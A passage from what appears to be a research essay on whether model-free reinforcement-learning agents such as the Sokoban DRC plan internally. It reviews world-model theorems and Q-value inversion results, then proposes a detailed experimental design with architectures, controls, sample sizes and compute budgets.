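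If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, for example, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. For example, a robot has a worn button that works 70% of the time. Its goal is to press the button ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of the two. "More than r" is the better bet when r is 6, with a 65% chance, but "at most r" is better when r is 7, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches bets between 6 and 7, and an observer can infer from the switch that the button works roughly 70% of the time.

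The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban DRC, because that agent meets only some of its assumptions:

| Assumption | Does the Sokoban DRC meet it? |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and its rules never change | yes |
| The agent sees the whole state | yes |
| The agent can get from every state to every other | no, a box in a corner stays there |
| The agent can pursue many different goals | no, its goal is always to finish the level |

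The proof needs the agent to return to the same state and try the same action many times. In Sokoban, a single push can make that impossible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to partly hidden environments, which would matter for a setting like ForageWorld. The result for random agents requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate of the environment. The extension still assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other and can pursue many goals.

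Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans. Someone could use a perfect planner to fill in a table with the best action for every history and every goal, and an agent could then look up each action. This agent would achieve every goal as well as possible, so the theorem would hold for it, and anyone could recover the transition probabilities by querying it. Yet it would act without predicting possible futures or comparing consequences. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

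A real network is much too small to hold such a table, so it has to compress it, and planning with a model may be a good way to do that. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the network and on what training can find, and the theorem doesn't account for either.

The theorem is also little help in predicting what a probe would find. Richens and colleagues note that the agent's activations must encode the model, since the agent's choices depend on those activations. But their method collects single choices from many runs with different goals. No one run has to contain the whole model, so a probe that reads the activations from one run could miss it.

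### Models inside value functions

Some model-free agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for each action in each state. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when these values determine a unique model of the environment.

Findings about planning inside model-free agents often don't hold for other architectures and environments. If an agent in a maze earns a reward only at the exit and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the best possible value of a square *d* steps from the exit is γᵈ. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the Q-values show that an action brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of the two squares it leads to.

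Other rewards can remove such ties. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, a single reward function is enough to determine a unique model in almost all cases, provided that its values have no special pattern. In a finite stochastic environment, they guarantee a unique model for almost all sets of reward functions with at least as many goals as states. Sokoban's reward has a special pattern, because many different boards are the same number of steps and box placements from the end. Their results also exclude agents like the DRC, which estimates only the value of the current position and has no Q-values.

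Their experiments show that a model-free agent's values can contain an accurate model of its environment. They trained an agent to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to four positions. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the environment model they extracted from these values had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as possible on unfamiliar goals, such as reaching a certain joint velocity, although the original agent had been trained only to reach positions.

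The experiment is impressive evidence about what information the agent contains, but the researchers' own algorithm did the planning. The original agent may never have used the extracted model to choose an action, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that planning exists inside model-free agents.

Another of their results concerns convergence in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real environment. The agents apparently learned the same things, including the same mistakes, despite their different goals. The shared mistakes might also come from the extraction method, which would tend to err in similar ways both times.

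The theorem of Richens and colleagues is compatible with the experiments of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, even though some systems in those experiments earned high rewards while their built-in models predicted badly. Each of those systems was trained for one task, so the theorem doesn't require it to have an accurate model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested only the component designed to predict, and a network may store what it has learned about its environment elsewhere.

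### What the task demands and what the network supplies

A finding about the DRC is more likely to carry over if it comes from the demands of the task than if it comes from the DRC's design. Most parts of the Sokoban mechanism seem to depend on both. The following division is an interpretation of the findings:

| Part of the mechanism | What Sokoban contributes | What the DRC contributes |
|---|---|---|
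| Predicting where a box goes | a push moves a box by one square | a three-by-three kernel is just large enough to express this |
| Building routes from both ends | the boxes and targets are visible from the start | a convolution works on every square at once |
| A map of arrows | the same rules apply on every square | the hidden state has a position for each square |
| Long-term and short-term channels | two boxes may cross one square in different directions | a map has no place to record when a move happens |
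| Erasing blocked routes | some pushes are impossible or fatal | negative values travel back along the route, one square per layer |
| Keeping one route | the agent can make only one move at a time | the memory preserves the choice |
| Pacing | an early mistake can lose the level | the number of ticks per step is fixed |

A good player in any architecture needs some version of most entries in the middle column. For example, it has to distinguish possible pushes from impossible ones and settle on a route. The entries in the right column could all be different in another network. A network that stored a timed list of moves would handle crossing routes without needing separate long-term and short-term channels.

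The form of the input matters too, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found in CartPole. They gave LeWM, one of their model-based systems, the exact physical state of the cart and pole after passing it through zero to three layers of reversible scrambling, which lost no information. The task and learning method stayed the same, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer of scrambling and failed with two or three.

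In another experiment, they gave three image-based systems the true velocities as well. TD-MPC2's ten-step prediction score rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3 did not improve. The same extra information can therefore have different effects in different architectures.

If researchers gave the DRC its board as a shuffled list of coordinates instead of a picture, the task would be the same, but the three-by-three kernels would no longer connect neighbouring squares, so the network probably could not extend paths in the same way.

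### How far a route can grow in one layer

The strongest reason to expect different algorithms in different architectures is how fast information travels through them. A three-by-three convolution moves it by one square. If a route grows from both ends, *m* layers can cover at most about 2*m* squares, so a route of length L needs at least L/2 layers. DRC(3,3) applies nine layers per environment step, so it could connect at most about 18 squares in that time. Erasing a route takes longer, because a negative value may have to travel the route's whole length.

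The DRC's pooling mechanism is faster, but it carries only summaries of the whole board, which can't show a route.

Attention has no such limit, since each position can read directly from any other. Suppose that every square on a route stores a pointer N₁(s) to the next square. In one layer of attention, each square can look up the square it points to and copy that square's pointer:

N₂(s) = N₁(N₁(s)), then N₄(s) = N₂(N₂(s)), and so on

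The reach doubles with each layer, so six layers are enough to follow a route of 64 squares. Convolutions would need at least 32 layers, even working from both ends. This doubling works only if each square already has a single next square, as in a corridor. On open floor, the network would first have to choose a direction for each square.

A transformer that played Sokoban could therefore find long routes without building them square by square. The chess network Leela provides some evidence for this, because one of its attention heads seems to move information directly from the destination square of a later move to the destination square of the first move.

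But a network may not learn a shortcut even if its architecture permits one. The tree-solving transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed also uses attention, and in principle it could have doubled the number of connections it traces with each layer. Instead, for nearby goals, it climbs the tree one connection per layer, much as the DRC extends a path one square at a time. Knowing the architecture therefore helps more with ruling out methods than with predicting which one a network will learn.

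### Expectations for other networks

A recurrent network with a flat memory, such as an ordinary LSTM or the GRU in ForageWorld, would need separate weights for extending a path at each square, because its memory has no positions that correspond to squares. The DRC learns one set of kernels for extending a path to the right and applies it on all 64 squares inside the outer wall of a Boxoban level. For four directions, a network with a flat memory would need 256 rules instead of four, and training could improve each one only on levels where a route crosses that square.

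One would expect a network with a flat memory to learn path extension slowly and unevenly, if at all. But every number in a flat memory can affect every other in a single update, so distance is no obstacle. The network might instead store a short list of moves or just a destination. In the 2019 study, the LSTM without a spatial layout solved fewer levels than the DRC and gained nothing from thinking steps. This fits the expectation, but an LSTM that doesn't plan at all would give the same result.

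The same reasoning leads to these expectations for other cases. They are predictions from the design of each network, not findings:

| Network and task | What should carry over from the DRC(3,3) | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| DRC of another size, Sokoban | path extension and pruning | number of channels, distance covered per step |
| Convolutional ResNet, Sokoban | a map of squares, growth by one square per convolution | separate kernels in each block, no route stored between moves |
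| Transformer with a position for each square, Sokoban | a map of squares | direct links between distant squares, fewer layers for long routes |
| LSTM or GRU with a flat memory, Sokoban | memory of a plan between moves | no map of squares, perhaps a list of moves or a destination |
| DRC, grid game with moving opponents | a map of squares, growth by one square per convolution | less use for long-term channels, since old plans go out of date |
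| Fully connected network, robot control | little that is specific to the DRC | no squares to map and no separate pushes to chain together |

If these expectations are right, the mechanism claim is most plausible for convolutional networks, especially recurrent ones, that play grid puzzles. For transformers, it might hold only in a looser form, in which a network builds routes from both ends and drops the blocked ones. A language model's piecemeal circuits for planned words would not fit even this looser form.

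The claim that planning exists in model-free agents does not depend on their sharing a mechanism. A transformer that followed pointers from square to square on the board and chose its moves by comparing where they led would also be planning, though with a different algorithm from the DRC's. Researchers who looked only for path channels and extension kernels would miss that algorithm.

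## Which experiments would settle the question

Bush and colleagues propose extending their method to other agents and environments, and think it would be especially helpful to learn how architecture and environment dynamics affect whether planning emerges. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) name other networks and games in which the learned algorithm might differ. Neither group specifies how to sample the agents, which controls to run or what result would count against a claim. The design below is one way to fill those gaps. Any part without a cited source is a suggestion that these researchers have not endorsed.

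### Which agents the claim covers

A study has to start from a narrower class than "model-free agents", which is too broad to sample. One workable class is agents with 1 to 10 million parameters that learn from reward alone, starting from random weights, in tasks where short-sighted moves lose reward.

Random starting weights exclude pretrained language models, whose planning may come from human text. "Reward alone" excludes agents with an auxiliary task. The readable future positions in ForageWorld depended on such a task. The condition about short-sighted moves excludes tasks where a reflex is enough, because finding no planning there would be unsurprising. To check this condition, researchers could train an agent to maximise only its next reward. If that agent does nearly as well as the others, the task doesn't need foresight.

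### What to vary

The DRC combines a memory with a position for each square, and comparing it with four other architectures would separate the effects of these features. A ResNet has only the positions, a flat LSTM has only the memory, and a fully connected network has neither. A transformer with a position for each square adds direct links between distant squares.

The environments should differ from Sokoban in one respect at a time. Mini PacMan differs in several, so a weak result there doesn't identify the cause. Four modified versions of Sokoban would be more informative:

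| Version | What changes | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery | each push fails 10% of the time | whether the network still makes long plans when chance can upset them |
| Windowed | the agent sees only the squares near it | whether it can plan over squares that it remembers |
| Reversible | the agent can also pull boxes | whether planning depends on mistakes being fatal |
| Scrambled | the input lists the squares in a fixed random order | whether planning depends on a picture-like input |

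The scrambled version has the same rules and information as the original. Scrambling should make no difference to a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't take into account which inputs are neighbours, but a DRC may never learn the scrambled version well.

Experiments also need to vary the training algorithm. Both Sokoban teams used IMPALA, an actor-critic method, and trained one network to both choose actions and estimate future reward. The network might learn to represent its future moves only to make that estimate, and not use them to choose actions. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the DRC does use its path channels for the estimate. Some agents should have a separate network for estimating future reward. If a plan still appears in the network that chooses actions, the estimate can't be the reason for it. Q-learning, which chooses actions by their estimated future reward,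 would be a bigger change.

### Matching competence

If a DRC shows a plan and a weaker network doesn't, the difference might come from skill and not from architecture. The success rates that Taufeeque and colleagues published in 2024 show how to choose comparable networks:

| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved (%) | Medium levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 |
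| ResNet | 1 billion | 95.4 | 50.0 |
| DRC(3,3) | 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 |
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9 | 59.4 |

The DRC at 100 million steps and the ResNet at 1 billion perform similarly on both unfiltered and medium levels. The other two networks perform similarly on unfiltered levels but are seven points apart on medium ones, so researchers should match agents on the levels used in the tests. Even the first pair differs tenfold in training steps, which is unavoidable if one architecture learns faster.

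A flat LSTM is harder to match with a DRC of equal performance. In the 2019 study, the DRC needed only 20 million steps to beat the score the LSTM reached after a billion. In the DRC Taufeeque and colleagues later analysed, the winner-takes-all weights had only just formed by that point. A DRC as weak as the LSTM might therefore not have a finished planning mechanism either. Both networks could reach a high score on smaller boards with two boxes.

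The experiments also need to tune each architecture equally. Taufeeque and colleagues tuned their training settings on the ResNet and DRC(3,3) and used them unchanged for DRC(1,1), whose learning curve did not match the one from 2019. A transformer with settings chosen for a DRC might fail to plan only because it trained badly.

### Three tests for each agent

For this study, an agent would count as planning if it passed three tests, each of which has a precedent in the Sokoban work or the chess work:

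- **Reading.** A probe predicts moves well ahead of time, and does so much better than the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.
- **Distant edit.** Changing the network's representation of a later part of the route changes the move that the agent makes now.
- **Consequence.** Changing the network's representation of an outcome, for example by marking the far end of a route as blocked, makes the network drop that route and the agent take another.

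The distant edit must exclude the agent's current square. Bush and colleagues repeated their route experiments without marking the short route as "never", and edited only the start of the long route. The edits worked less often, and the success rate fell much more for the agent's own path than for box routes. The choice of squares can therefore determine whether an agent passes the test.

The strength of the edit can also affect the result. Bush and colleagues found that weak edits did little and strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues searched over strengths for each probe and reported the best. A fairer procedure would choose the strength that most outperforms random vectors on practice levels, then use it on new levels. The same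 rule can apply to every architecture even if the resulting strengths differ.

### Fixing the concepts in advance

Researchers can reasonably try several concepts in a new environment, as Bush and colleagues did in Mini PacMan, but they need other networks to confirm the result. For each combination of architecture and environment, they could train seven networks, use two to choose the concepts, and test those concepts on the other five.

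Before examining the five networks, the team would write down the labels, the horizon, the size of the probes, and the rules for choosing a layer and setting the edit strength. It would still have to train new probes for each network, because networks trained from different seeds store the same information in different channels, and because the labels depend on what each agent goes on to do. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes at every checkpoint for the second reason.

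The experiments should test for more than maps of arrows, because a network with a flat memory might instead store a timed list of moves, a set of squares to visit or a series of intermediate destinations. Testing four concepts raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so each test should use a significance threshold of 0.0125 (0.05/4).

### Controls

**Agents with a built-in planner** could be used to check whether the tests find planning where everyone agrees it exists. Bush and colleagues list several such agents, from AlphaZero, which has a known model and a hand-written search, to Thinker, which learns both. They use the list to compare definitions, but some of the agents would also make good controls.

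MuZero would be a poor choice for testing the probes, because its search tree is in a program outside its neural networks and a probe on the networks could miss it. A value iteration network is better because it plans in its activations. It also nearly matched the DRC in the 2019 Gridworld task after ten million steps. Its route comes from comparing the values of neighbouring locations, so a probe that reads one value at a time could miss it, but researchers would find this out before testing networks that aren't known to plan. For Sokoban, they could use I2A and compare the futures it generates with those the probes decode.

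**Agents that gain nothing from foresight** show whether the tests detect planning where there is none. One example would be a maze agent that earns a point for each move that follows the left-hand wall and is trained to maximize only its next reward. This agent might pass the reading test, but it should fail the distant edit. A second agent with the same architecture would train in the same mazes for a reward at the exit, so that only the value of foresight would differ.

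A graded version of this control would change only the discount factor γ. Both Sokoban teams used 0.97. Leaving aside all other rewards and penalties, the 10 points for finishing a level *t* steps from now outweigh 1 point now if

10·γᵗ > 1

| Discount factor | Longest delay at which finishing is worth more |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 75 steps |
| 0.9 | 21 steps |
| 0.5 | 3 steps |
| 0 | none |

If the tests measure planning, they should find shorter plans as the discount factor γ falls. Agents with a low γ will also solve fewer levels, so this experiment can complement the one with the wall-following agent but can't replace it.

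**Untrained networks** show what the search for a plan finds by chance or from the raw layout of the board. This control matters most for automatic methods. If Taufeeque and colleagues used the same 25 shifts for the extra DRC seeds as for the main network, their labelling method tried 25 × 2 × 4 = 200 combinations of shift, sign and direction per channel for boxes and another 200 for the agent. That makes 38,400 combinations over 96 channels. Some channels of an untrained network might pass too, for instance because they respond to boxes and a box's next push starts from its current square. The number of channels that pass in untrained copies should be the baseline.

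Some of the evidence will still depend on judgement, for example about whether a decoded route looks like a revised plan. The people judging shouldn't know which networks are controls.

### How many networks

Suppose that every training run has the same chance *p* of producing a network that passes the tests. The chance that *n* runs all pass is *p*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

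p = 0.05^(1/n)

For the four extra DRC(3,3) seeds, the bound is 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. A bound of 95% needs 59 passes in 59 runs, and a single failure raises the requirement to 93 runs:

| To show that at least this share of runs pass | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The same calculation works for failures. If none of 14 runs pass, the upper bound on the share that would pass is about 19%.

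These numbers apply to runs of one architecture in one environment. Suppose half of all architectures always produce planners and the rest never do. A team that picks one architecture at random and trains 59 seeds has a 50% chance of seeing 59 passes, and would then report a lower bound of 95% on the pass rate. That bound would be correct for the chosen architecture but not for architectures in general, because all 59 seeds test the same one.

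A standard formula for clustered samples expresses this as an effective sample size. With *A* architectures and *S* seeds of each, it is

n = A·S / (1 + (S − 1)·ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the seeds of one architecture are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than seeds of different architectures, and 1 if they always give the same result. If ρ is 0.5, 60 seeds of one architecture are worth about two independent networks, while five seeds of each of 12 architectures are worth 20. The existing data can't provide an estimate of ρ, since DRC(3,3) is the only architecture with a published comparison of internal mechanisms across several seeds.

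The formula also assumes that the architectures are a random sample of the class, which five hand-picked ones are not. A team could get a random sample by defining the class by a list of settings, such as layer type, depth, width and whether there is a memory, and drawing combinations at random. Environments would also need to be sampled this way for the claim to cover them.

Testing one network on more levels doesn't show how much agents vary. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used 24,000 data points for their main interventions, all from one network. Bush and colleagues calculated the margins of error for their route interventions from five probes on one agent. In both cases, the numbers measure only how well the researchers know the agent they studied.

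Testing on more levels does help detect small effects within a single agent. DRC(1,9) solved about eight more of 1,000 medium levels when given thinking steps. Suppose it solved 40 levels only with the extra steps and 32 only without them. The standard error of the difference would be about √(40 + 32), or 8.5 levels, so the gain could easily be chance. On all 50,000 medium validation levels, the same rates would give a gain of 400 levels with a standard error of 60.

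The tests themselves will make mistakes, and the controls show how often. If they detect a share *d* of the built-in planners and wrongly pass a share *f* of the agents that don't need foresight, then

share that plan = (share that pass − f) / (d − f)

If 60% of agents pass, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, the estimate is 71%. The estimate assumes that learned planners are as easy to detect as built-in ones, which may be optimistic.

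### Decision rules

A team should decide what each result would mean before it sees the data:

| Claim | Supported if | Narrowed if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | at least one agent passes all three tests and the control agents give the expected results | agents pass only for part of the task, such as the route of a single box | no finite set of failures can refute it, but the evidence fails if wall-following agents pass as often |
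| Mechanism | all the architectures in the class share a fixed list of steps, confirmed by interventions | only some of them do, such as those with convolutions | an agent in the class plans by a clearly different algorithm |
| Prevalence | the lower bound on the share that plan is above 50% | this holds only for some architectures or environments | the upper bound is below 50% |

For the mechanism claim, the list could have three steps: routes grow from both ends, obstacles erase the routes leading to them, and competing routes suppress each other. A counterexample would need positive evidence of another algorithm, because a team that fails to find one of these steps may have looked in the wrong place. One such test would measure how far a decoded route extends after each layer. The length should grow by a fixed amount per layer if the network copies the route square by square, but double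 with each layer if it follows pointers.

Competition between routes can also have a number. To track it during training, Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the weights from each direction's short-term channels to themselves (*s*) and to the other directions (*x*), and calculated

W = (s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

In the main network, *s* ends near 0.5 and *x* near −0.2, so W is 1. If *x* were +0.2, the directions would weakly support each other instead of competing, and W would be 0.43. Reporting W for each seed would therefore show which of the extra DRCs have a winner-takes-all mechanism. W is also 1 when both weights have the right signs but are tiny, so a team should report *s* and *x* as well. Other architectures may have no channels for directions, but researchers could still strengthen one of two equal routes and see whether the other fades.

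Many results would not settle the prevalence claim. If three of five randomly drawn architectures produce planners, the one-sided 95% bounds on the share that do are 19% and 92%, which neither support nor refute "usually". Even five out of five would only just support it, with a lower bound of 55%.

### The smallest useful set and its cost

Published training budgets vary widely. Bush and colleagues trained their five networks for 950 million steps in total. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five seeds of each of three architectures for 2 billion steps each, or 30 billion in all. They used another 9.6 billion steps to train the 12 networks in their experiment with a "do nothing" action.

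For most of the new networks, 250 million steps is a reasonable starting point. Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 97.3% of unseen levels after that much training. In the networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by 70 million. A study could then proceed in four stages:

| Stage | Networks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Existing networks | five DRC(1,1)s, five ResNets and untrained copies | none |
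| Controls | 14 value iteration networks at 10 million steps, 14 wall-following agents at 100 million | 1.5 billion |
| New architecture in Sokoban | ten tuning runs at 100 million, seven transformers at 250 million | 2.8 billion |
| New environments | seven DRCs and seven transformers in each of the four versions, at 250 million | 14 billion |

Experiments on the existing networks would take the least effort. Taufeeque and colleagues state that they have released all their models and tools. If the release includes every seed, researchers could run the missing interventions on DRC(1,1) and the nine-block ResNet without training new networks. They could also look for extension kernels in the ResNets' weights.

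The first three stages are the smallest set that would tell us much about other architectures. They need about 4.3 billion steps, slightly more than two of Taufeeque and colleagues' training runs combined. All four stages need about 18 billion, or 60% of the steps Taufeeque and colleagues used to train their 15 main networks. At an assumed speed of 20,000 steps per second, the first three stages would take about 60 hours and all four about 11 days. A transformer may run more slowly than a DRC and may also need more steps, as the ResNet did. Analyzing the weights would probably take far longer than training, since Taufeeque and colleagues did much of their analysis by eye.

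The team should run the controls before it trains the new architectures. If the value iteration networks fail the tests or the wall-following agents pass them, the team has to fix the tests first. If the controls give the expected results and the transformers pass all three tests, the existence claim no longer rests only on recurrent and convolutional networks. The length of the decoded routes after each layer would then show whether the mechanism claim can include transformers. If the transformers play equally well but fail the distant edit, the team should try the other concepts on its two exploratory networks before concluding that the transformers don't plan.
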